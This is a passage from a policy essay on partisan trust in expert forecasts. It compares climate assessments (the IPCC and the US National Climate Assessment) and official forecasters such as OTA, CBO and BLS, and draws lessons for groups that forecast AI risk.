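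DiGiuseppe and Robison think the identity account fits best. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, whereas people who had dismissed the source should have lost interest. But a careful person would also argue with an adviser who may be biased. Other results count against the identity account. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive whether or not the person's own party favours the mistaken belief, and its effect was not significantly stronger among committed partisans or those who most disliked the other party. If people had been defending their party's position, those groups should have resisted most.

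The experiment consisted of one short conversation with one company's model. Participants who saw the strongest warning also became less willing to support politicians using AI to gather information on policy. Voters who come to distrust a source may therefore object when their representatives rely on it.

### Winning trust back

The most promising way to restore trust is to have the message come from people whom the audience does not expect to agree with it. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) gave people articles containing false claims about climate change, followed by the same kind of correction attributed to a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Republicans were the most persuasive source, whatever the reader's own party.

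This favours the Bayesian account, in which a report that goes against the source's suspected lean is strong evidence for every reader. Identity could explain why Republican listeners were persuaded, because a fellow Republican had shown that a loyal party member could accept the science. But it doesn't easily explain why a Republican would persuade Democrats better than a Democrat or a scientist would.

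Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who speak against their party's position are persuasive partly because such statements are rare and risky. They point to Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Such statements are a poor basis for a strategy, because forecasters cannot recruit Republican allies at will, and if a dozen Republican senators began quoting the same forecast, each would surprise listeners less than the last.

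A chatbot imitation of the method worked less well. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that took on a party identity. For some, the chatbot was a member of their own party who disagreed with them, and for others it was a member of the opposing party who agreed. The gap between participants' feelings toward the two parties ended about 7% narrower in the first group and 11% narrower in the second than among people whose chatbot was an agreeing member of their own party. But participants' own positions on the issue did not change, and almost every effect had disappeared after a month.

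The results may differ partly because Kim and colleagues discussed policy preferences, whereas Benegal and Scruggs corrected a fact. A chatbot playing a Republican also risks nothing by breaking with the party, so on the Bayesian account, it should persuade less than a real politician. Either way, hearing once from an unexpected source is unlikely to restore trust for long.

Changing how experts talk about policy can also reduce the political divide in trust. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, showed Germans news reports about closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves. In some versions a scientist said that the research proved what the government should do. In others the scientist offered the same policy as one option and acknowledged that research could not settle the questions of value involved. The second approach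 narrowed the divide, mainly by raising trust among people whose policy preferences the advice challenged.

Forecasters can easily show the same modesty by publishing a probability, saying which considerations it leaves out, and declining to name a policy. Post and Bienzeisler explain that both accounts predict the benefit, because modesty makes a scientist look less politically motivated and makes the findings less threatening. But readers can still infer a policy from a probability. Post and Bienzeisler cite Campbell and Kay (2014), who found that Republicans doubted climate change more when they associated it with government regulation and less when they associated it with free-market solutions. Like Kahan's geoengineering study, this fits the identity account. For AI risk, the free-market solution might be insurance or liability law.

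Another approach is to report how many experts agree. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2018) told Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change, then asked what share of scientists accepted it. In a summary for the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2017), they reported that the message narrowed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' estimates at every level of education. Educated conservatives, who were especially doubtful at first, also moved toward the true figure. If people were rejecting whatever threatened their group, those participants should have resisted the message, so the result favours the Bayesian account. But believing that scientists agree is a smaller change than believing that they are right, and a much smaller one than supporting a policy.

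AI forecasters could not honestly send such a message about extinction because their estimates differ too much, but they could do so on narrower points. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed about the risk but agreed on some of the evidence that would change their minds. In a joint statement of that kind, known opponents would be agreeing with each other, and each side would be saying something that goes against its suspected bias.

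### Officials as subjects

The experiments so far studied members of the public or scientists. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied officials at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked the officials what effect they expected a development programme to have, showed them evidence, and asked again. Officials changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. A forecast of AI catastrophe is bad news, so officials may give it too little weight even when they trust the source. If they also ignore uncertainty, they may treat a well-tested forecast of 10% and a speculative one alike.

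Officials can use evidence well when the subject is not partisan. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), by contrast, gave 954 Danish politicians data on public and private services, a subject on which left and right disagree. Consistent with the identity account, the politicians misread figures that went against their existing views, and more evidence made the problem worse.

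None of these researchers varied the political label of the source. The closest evidence comes from 135 journalists in several countries, whom Alabrese and colleagues asked to rate the same kind of fictional scientist. Journalists judge sources as part of their job, but these journalists showed the same bias as the public. Liberal journalists were seven times less likely to rate a Republican scientist's credibility favourably than a Democrat's, and conservative journalists were four times less likely to rate a Democrat's favourably than a Republican's. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that professional experience protects people from the influence of political labels.

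Officials might still react less than Zhang's participants did. Those who work on AI already know who funds the forecasters, and Zhang's results suggest that a label has much less effect on people who expected it. Officials also hear competing arguments, while participants in these experiments heard one message and no reply. An agency official who needs a number for a decision has a practical reason to disregard its source, as the regular orange-juice drinkers perhaps did.

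Zhang's participants chose what to read in private, but legislators cite their sources in public. A senator may therefore stop quoting a forecast once it has a political label and still believe it, and surveys of trust would not detect this.

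## Climate assessments: what politicisation changed and what it did not

Zhang's participants answered questions within minutes of reading one message about *Nature*, whereas climate scientists have had a political label for a generation. US legislators and agencies have had official climate assessments since 1990, and for most of that time one of the two main parties has distrusted the people who write them. That is long enough to see which uses of their work ended because of the label and which continued.

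### How the IPCC writes an assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose members are governments. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years it publishes an assessment of existing research in three volumes, covering the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis.

Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses authors from the nominees. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the bureau looks for a range of disciplines and countries and mixes newcomers with people who have done the job before. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft and on a short Summary for Policymakers. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors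 have dealt with every substantive comment, and the IPCC eventually publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until everyone agrees. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without this review. The authors' job in the meeting is to make sure that any new wording matches the underlying chapters, according to another IPCC fact sheet (2024). Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes sessions that last a week and run through the final nights. Katharine Mach, who led a study of the revisions, found that they mostly made the summaries longer, and that most of the growth came before the meeting, when authors answered governments' written comments.

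Line-by-line approval is the main source of the IPCC's authority with governments. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck treats it as a negotiation that gives governments ownership of the text. A minister can dismiss a journal article more easily than a sentence that the minister's own delegation accepted. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia have agreed to summaries that blame fossil fuels for warming, and because they had reason to object, their agreement is far more convincing than that of countries that already wanted to cut emissions. But approval also lets any government hold out for weaker wording. Merner (2025), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained of this in *Delays and Disagreements* after a session in Hangzhou.

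Authors also follow rules for expressing uncertainty. They state their confidence in a finding, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, and sometimes add a likelihood, such as "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%.

### Attacks, an error and repairs

The first big fight was over Chapter 8 of the 1995 IPCC assessment, on whether people had already changed the climate. Its lead author, Benjamin Santer, revised the chapter after a meeting at which governments had discussed it. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on greenhouse gases, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" in a memo to the media. Climate Files' *1996 GCC “The IPCC* reproduces the memo. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who chaired a conservative think tank at the time, accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review.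 According to Edwards and Schneider's *The 1995 IPCC Report*, he quoted sentences missing from the final version and argued that the cuts had removed hints of scepticism.

Santer had in fact deleted the sentences. He explained on RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, that the chapter had both an executive summary and a concluding summary, and that critics had objected to the repetition. He dropped the concluding summary and moved about half of its content elsewhere in the chapter, which still discussed uncertainty at length. The charge of misconduct was unfounded but easy to make, because anyone could quote a deleted sentence and few people would read the whole chapter to find where the point had moved. Once governments accept a report, the IPCC's current rules allow only minor editing and changes that keep the report consistent with the summary, and the IPCC must identify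 the consistency changes in writing.

In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Bloggers quoted lines from them as proof of fraud. A parliamentary committee and an independent review led by Muir Russell found no fraud, though the Russell review criticised the scientists for not being open enough with their data. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared national surveys from before and after the leak and found that Americans' trust in climate scientists had fallen, mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist views. Concern about the climate also fell, and a recession between the two surveys may explain part of that drop, but it is a poor explanation for why conservatives in particular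 lost trust in scientists.

A real mistake came to light within weeks. The 2007 assessment had stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon. The date came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine, and the assessment's authors had not acted on reviewers' doubts about the passage. It was one claim among thousands, but it exaggerated the danger, which is the kind of error a suspicious reader would expect.

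The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, responded on March 10, 2010 by asking the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC (IAP, *InterAcademy Council Report Recommends Fundamental Reform*). The reviewers examined the IPCC's procedures, not its scientific conclusions (PBS, *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat*, 2010). Their report, *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010), had four main recommendations (SCNAT, *Review of the IPCC Assessment Procedure*). The IPCC should adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders, authors, review editors and the staff who work on content, limit its senior leaders to one assessment, include people from outside climate science on an executive committee, and enforce its existing review rules. The report led the IPCC to adopt a conflict-of-interest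 policy and set up an executive committee in 2011, though it did not take up every recommendation.

The Council's advice on uncertainty matters more for AI. It criticised the 2007 volume on impacts for attaching "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence or were too vague to be wrong. It advised authors to give a numerical probability only when they have enough evidence for one, and the IPCC's guidance for its next assessment followed the same principle. Under that rule, an author could publish a probability for AI systems' test scores next year, but probably not for extinction by 2100.

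### The US National Climate Assessment

The United States also has its own climate assessment. In the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which grew out of a Reagan administration plan, Congress set up a research programme across federal agencies and required it to assess climate change at least every four years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), the programme published editions in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–18 and 2023. The nine-year gap after the first edition broke the law, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the George W. Bush administration to produce the overdue work.

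Scientists still wrote the assessment during Donald Trump's first term, and Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) stresses that his administration released the fourth edition. When reporters asked Trump about its warnings of economic damage, he said he didn't believe them. He ignored the findings, but states, companies and courts could still read them.

In April 2025, during its second term, the administration stopped work on the sixth edition and dismissed its authors. By July the programme's website was offline. The Congressional Research Service puts the legal deadline for the sixth edition at 2027.

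Energy Secretary Chris Wright meanwhile commissioned a rival assessment from five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Their July 2025 report concluded that warming from carbon dioxide might do less damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on the report when it proposed repealing the endangerment finding, its 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health. That finding is the legal basis for regulating those gases.

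Dozens of independent scientists published a rebuttal. Two advocacy groups sued on procedural grounds under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to have balanced membership and meet in the open. Wright disbanded the five-member group in early September 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). In December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The records it then had to release indicated that the group had held at least 18 secret meetings, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. On January 30, 2026, the court ruled that the group had been subject to the Act (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*).

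The National Academies, which advise the government on science, called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute" in their own review, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). When the EPA completed its repeal in February 2026, it dropped the Energy Department's report, citing concerns that commenters had raised, and described the repeal as "a matter of statutory interpretation". It relied instead on legal arguments, including that the law covers only pollution with local or regional effects and that emissions from any single American sector are too small a share of the world's total to justify regulation (Guillén and Chemnick, *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, 2026).

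The administration, whose president calls climate change a hoax, therefore chose not to argue about the science when it had to defend itself in court. It may simply have thought that a legal argument would last longer, since a Supreme Court win would bind later presidents whatever the evidence. But environmental groups had warned that the agency could lose if it didn't answer the National Academies, and the agency seems to have taken that warning seriously.

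The withdrawals continued nonetheless on January 7, 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN's climate treaty. The Federal Register published the order as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the administration's objection that many of the bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that withdrawing from a UN body means the government stops taking part in it and paying for it.

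In July 2026 the White House revived the domestic research programme, but the assessment was still halted. S&P Global (2026) reported that the programme's new director was Matthew Wielicki, a geologist who disputes mainstream climate science. According to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*, he had recently called climate change an "imaginary problem".

### The worst case

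On August 25, 2026, Wielicki's programme proposed adding caveats to the 2023 assessment that would call the highest emissions scenario "implausible". Climate scientists partly agreed with the programme on this point, and UN scientists had said much the same earlier in the year, as reported in SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026).

The scenario supposes that by 2100 greenhouse gases and other human influences will be adding 8.5 watts of heat to each square metre of the planet. Kopp (2026), a climate scientist at Rutgers University, concedes in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* that nobody should treat this as the expected future. It was the 90th percentile of the no-policy projections published by 2007, and policy and cheaper clean technology have since made it much less likely. Kopp cites a newer set of projections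 with a median of 5.1 watts and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5.

Kopp still wanted the amendment withdrawn. The 2023 assessment had already labelled the scenario "Very High". The same projections give only a 1% chance of a result below 2.6 watts, but the proposal includes no caveat about the most optimistic scenario, as Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) point out in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*. Kopp's main objection is that unlikely outcomes can still matter for policy. Engineers design flood defences, and regulators test banks, against events they do not expect. Scientists also run the high-emissions scenario because it pushes more of their models to 4°C of warming, which lets them study the effects of warming that remains possible even with lower emissions.

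This argument is probably familiar to forecasters of AI risk. A forecast that gives catastrophe a 5% chance does not predict that it will happen, so an opponent can call catastrophe far-fetched without disputing the figure.

Climate scientists had also published a less alarming finding, which went against their suspected lean and, on the Bayesian account, should have made doubters more willing to believe the rest of their work. Officials quoted the reassuring part and kept the sixth assessment halted. This fits the identity account, which predicts that a sceptical group will welcome the first report and reject the next, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that officials had already settled on the policy and wanted a citation. Under either explanation, forecasters have little reason to think that publishing a low risk estimate will get a high one taken seriously, at least by officials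 already committed against them.

### Accurate projections and a widening party gap

Climate scientists' predictions from decades ago can now be checked against what happened, which isn't yet possible for forecasts of AI risk. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later temperatures. Ten were consistent with the observed warming.

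Some of the others had failed because a modeller has to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, and can get that wrong even when the physics is right. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of warming per unit of added heat, which removes most of the effect of the emissions assumption. On that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. James Hansen's 1988 projection had overestimated warming by about half, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many of the gases once used in refrigerators.

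Democrats and Republicans came to disagree more about climate change while those projections were coming true. In Gallup polls that the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright analysed, about half of each party said in the late 1990s that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans said so. In Pew surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58% in 2013 to 78% in 2023, while the Republican share stayed at a little under a quarter. A decade of accurate projections and the reforms of 2011 did not visibly persuade Republicans.

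"Major threat" is partly a judgment about values and cost, so someone could accept every temperature projection and still say climate change isn't one. Republican belief might also have fallen further if the projections had been wrong. Even so, accuracy wasn't enough to prevent the decline, and few voters would have known the projections were accurate, since hardly anyone checks a forecast from 1988.

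Party politics explains the timing better. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for action on global warming in autumn 1997. Opinion as a whole barely moved, because strong Democrats shifted toward the administration's view while strong Republicans shifted away from it. In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) compared polls with how often party leaders appeared in news coverage of climate change over a much longer period. They found that Republican doubt tended to rise after messages from Democratic leaders became more common in the news, rather than following Republican politicians or industry-funded sceptics, as might be expected. Republicans seem to have formed their position partly in reaction to Democrats taking up the cause.

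Evidence of this kind shows what came first, but something else, such as a bill in Congress, could have caused both the coverage and the doubt. Forecasters tend to worry about attacks by David Sacks or the Pentagon, which are cues from Republicans to Republicans. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, though, a Democratic senator who quotes a 10% risk at every hearing, believing it helps, could do as much harm to AI forecasting's standing with Republicans.

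Pew's climate figures also resemble YouGov's on AI, where nearly all the growth in worry since 2023 came from liberals.

### The uses that survived

Governments outside the United States continued to treat the IPCC as the authority. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on its findings when it ordered the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice treated IPCC reports as the best available science in its opinion on states' duties over climate change. The IPCC's statements also became firmer during the years it was under attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* traces the change from more than 95% confidence in 2013 that people were the main cause of recent warming to a finding in the latest assessment that left no room for doubt.

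The EPA's 2009 finding, which drew heavily on the IPCC and the National Climate Assessment, allowed the agency to regulate under three presidents, including Trump in his first term. The finding's repeal is now before a federal appeals court. As of mid-August 2026 the court had not scheduled arguments on the substance, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website sceptical of mainstream climate science. An assessment's credibility can help in court only when the case depends on the evidence, so if the EPA wins on its reading of the law, the court will have ended the regulations without anyone having refuted one.

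Scientists also continued the work outside government. A new body, the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, began nominating American experts as IPCC authors in 2025 after the government stopped coordinating US participation. SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026) describes how some of the cancelled national assessment's authors decided to carry on independently. Their version may be as accurate as an official one, but it won't have the status of a report that the government is legally required to send to Congress, and critics will be able to call it the work of people the administration dismissed.

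Institutions that review the science can also come under attack. Watts Up With That?'s *Climate Change Weekly # 589* (2026) reports that the National Academy of Sciences withdrew a climate chapter from its website in August 2026 and opened an investigation into how it was written. The website has an interest in the story, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing. But critics of climate science had again attacked procedure, as they did in 1996 and as critics of METR's conflict-of-interest checklist did in 2026.

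### How far AI resembles climate

Climate scientists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. They can calculate roughly how much warming a given amount will cause, then check the answer against thermometers. Nothing comparable connects measurements of today's AI systems to the chance that they will cause a catastrophe. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete is a little like a temperature record, because anyone can project it forward and check the projection within months. But someone who accepts the trend can still put the risk of extinction at almost zero, because the risk depends on what people and machines do with the ability.

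Climate scientists also agree with one another far more than AI researchers do. About 97% of them accept human-caused warming, whereas AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster range from zero to very high, with a median of 5%. Republicans who want to reject climate science therefore have to reject nearly the whole field, while a legislator who doubts a 10% risk from AI can cite well-qualified people who put it a hundred times lower.

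AI forecasters have two advantages over climate modellers. Their forecasts can be checked much sooner, since many of their questions resolve within a year, and they can copy Hausfather's method. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, much as climate modellers run separate emissions scenarios. Once the pace of progress is known, scorers can judge forecasters on the scenario that came about, so a wrong guess about the pace is not mistaken for a wrong view of the consequences. This works only for consequences that happen often enough to count, such as cyberattacks or job losses.

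The other advantage is timing. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in 2025, as they had been about the climate in the late 1990s, and the gap that had opened by 2026 was still modest on many questions. Climate scientists built most of their safeguards after the parties had split. An AI body could adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and publish its review comments now, while many Republicans still have no firm view.

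### Bodies modelled on the IPCC

Governments have tried to adapt the IPCC model to AI. The International AI Safety Report began at a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field, chairs it, and around a hundred experts contribute. About thirty countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition, which came out in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026. The report reviews evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and recommends no policies. Governments comment on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what goes in.

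In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau, from nominations by governments and others | The chair, advised by a panel that governments nominated | The General Assembly, on the secretary-general's recommendation |
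| Who settles the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About one year | One year |
| US position in 2026 | Ordered withdrawal | Declined to back the second edition | Voted against the membership |

Neither AI body adopted line-by-line approval. They could hardly have kept up with the technology if they had, because an assessment that took six years would describe AI systems nobody used any more. But without it, no government has agreed to the wording, so if a senator dismisses a passage in Bengio's report, nobody can reply that an American delegation approved it. Governments could instead approve a page or two of headline findings each year and leave the rest to the writers, although one reluctant government could then delay the most widely read part of the report.

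The United States took part in the first edition of the safety report under President Biden but, Time reported, declined to back the second. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

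The administration gave much the same reason for leaving the IPCC. Its objection concerns who may speak about AI on behalf of governments rather than whether the experts are right, so neither better review procedures nor a more conservative panel would answer it. As with the IPCC, Americans can still take part without their government, and two American academics sit on the UN panel.

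## Official forecasters in Washington: one abolished, one still used, one whose head was dismissed

A purely American body would at least avoid the objection that international organisations should not speak for the United States. Three official bodies in Washington can be compared with AI forecasters because each produced estimates for politicians and faced accusations of partisanship. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 but still relies on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still publishes its figures, but President Trump dismissed its head in August 2025.

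### The balanced board

Of the three, OTA's subject was the closest to AI forecasting. Congress set it up in 1972 to give early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, chose its director and set its policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its reports laid out options without recommending any. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) reports that a joint project of two think tanks found in 1991 that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided taking firm positions.

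Some Republicans disagreed. The board was balanced, but the minority had to request studies through committee chairs, and Democrats chaired every House committee until 1995, when OTA lost its funding. In 1980 the reporter Donald Lambro complained that OTA concentrated on the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, and always agreed with him.

The worst dispute was over missile defence. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Heritage generally praised OTA's quality controls, but worried about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Three outside analysts chosen by OTA's director commended OTA's missile defence study, but Heritage dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic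 congressman, later said that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so. The shield still didn't exist when OTA closed. OTA had good reason for its doubts, but that didn't win it any Republican defenders.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, called the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) "good, solid professionals" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Two other Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, wanted to move most of OTA's staff and money to the Congressional Research Service, but the transfer did not become law. OTA had cost about $22 million a year, and *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving from closing it largely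 symbolic.

Packard did not accuse OTA of bias, so the record doesn't show that Congress closed it because it was seen as partisan. More probably, the old complaints left few Republicans willing to fight for it. OTA's design gave both parties a say in what it studied, but no legislator needed its reports to get anything done. The law described them as "one factor" in legislation, to be used "whenever appropriate". Some took 18 months or more and arrived after the vote. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist quoted in Cato Unbound, judged OTA's role less "formalized or institutionalized" than those of its sister agencies. Even the board depended on goodwill, since the House never formally appointed its members in 1995.

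### The think tanks that filled the gap

Members of Congress can also get their facts from allies. The political scientist E. J. Fagan argues that both parties once relied on largely the same nonpartisan experts. His book *The Thinkers* traces how partisan think tanks displaced them, focusing on Heritage and the American Enterprise Institute on the right, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on the left.

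In *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann 2024), Fagan says Heritage grew out of annoyance at an American Enterprise Institute study of supersonic aircraft, published about a week after Congress voted on the subject. The institute's president said he had not been trying to influence the vote. Heritage's founders wanted research that would arrive in time to influence votes. Fagan adds that a small number of rich, ideological donors fund such think tanks, whereas parties in many other democracies control their own think tanks.

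Fagan, in *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, reports that Congress turned to these groups as it cut the budgets of its own research agencies, and that committees call more think tank witnesses on subjects where the parties disagree more. Parties that already disagree will look for friendly witnesses, so this pattern can't show that think tanks drove the parties apart. It does suggest a risk for AI forecasting groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute, which also depend on private donors and have no official standing to offset this. If a committee comes to see them as one side's researchers, it may invite researchers aligned with another side instead.

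Budget forecasters outside government already face accusations of partisanship. The Pinpoint Policy Institute, an advocacy group, questions whether the Yale Budget Lab is nonpartisan because its three leaders all worked for Democratic administrations. Critics of METR made the same kind of argument about its staff.

### The budget office both parties attack

CBO has less party balance at the top than OTA had. The speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint its director for four years after hearing from the two budget committees. Both officers normally belong to the majority party in their chamber, though the law requires them to disregard party when choosing. Either chamber can dismiss the director by a vote.

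CBO is protected because Congress uses its estimates to enforce budget rules, so even a senator who thinks an estimate is wrong has to deal with it to pass a bill. CBO estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. If a bill would break the budget limits, a senator can object, and overruling the objection usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority, but only if their effect on the deficit stays within set limits, which the Senate checks mainly against estimates from CBO and Congress's tax staff. People who know these rules are valuable. Fagan told Grossmann that when Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in 2010, think tank staff recently hired from CBO and the Congressional Research Service worked out how to finish President Obama's health care law through reconciliation.

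CBO also publishes reviews of its own forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) reported that its June 2024 projection had overestimated the fiscal year 2025 deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average error of 1.1% over the previous four decades. More than half of the error came from tariffs, which CBO had not tried to predict because it assumes that current policy will continue. Without customs duties, the error was 0.3%. CBO also adjusts for laws passed after the projection, so the review mostly tests its forecasting rather than its ability to guess what politicians will do. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025) compares its economic forecasts since 1976 with those of the administration and private forecasters.

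None of this has prevented attacks on CBO. In 2021 Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, disputed its finding that a $15 minimum wage would add to the deficit. In 2025 CBO estimated that President Trump's tax and spending law would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. While Congress was debating the bill, the White House press secretary complained that CBO's staff had donated to Democrats. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, had served in George W. Bush's Treasury, which might suggest a Republican lean, but the estimate did not persuade the White House.

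Senate Republicans got around CBO's estimate of the bill by voting to change the baseline. The new baseline assumed that the expiring 2017 tax cuts would continue, which made extending them appear free. Against that baseline, CBO estimated that the bill would save several hundred billion dollars. Republicans kept CBO as the forecaster because reconciliation still required an estimate.

The next dispute came in September 2025, when CBO forecast growth of 1.4% for the year and a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, compared this to the "doom-and-gloom forecasts" of Trump's first term (Fortune, 2025). The president's economic advisers had projected about 4% a year through 2028. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* puts actual growth at about 2.5% in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2% in 2026. CBO's 2025 forecast was too low, but its later forecast for 2026, 2.2%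 according to the American Action Forum, was much closer than the White House's. The comparison is rough because fiscal years end in September, and the committee warns that a miss doesn't by itself show a forecast was poor.

### The commissioner and the jobs figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates how many jobs the economy adds each month. Some employers reply late, so it revises its first estimate as more answers arrive. On August 1, 2025, it reported weak hiring in July and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump called the numbers "RIGGED" and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom President Biden had appointed.

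Trump gave no evidence for his accusation. The commissioner does not help produce the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, condemned the dismissal, as AP's *How reliable is the jobs data?* (2025) reported. A watchdog did find that BLS had released inflation and employment data at the wrong times in 2024, according to Revell's *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (2026), but those errors had nothing to do with inventing figures.

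Republicans were much readier than Democrats to accept the president's reasons, but many had no opinion. In a YouGov poll from August 9 to 11, 38% of Republicans called the dismissal justified and 9% unjustified, against 3% and 64% of Democrats. The effect on trust in the data was smaller:

| Share of adults, 2025 | Democrats, June | Democrats, September | Republicans, June | Republicans, September |
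|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust federal statistics | 69% | 63% | 47% | 46% |
| Say federal statistics are generally accurate | 50% | 41% | 31% | 26% |

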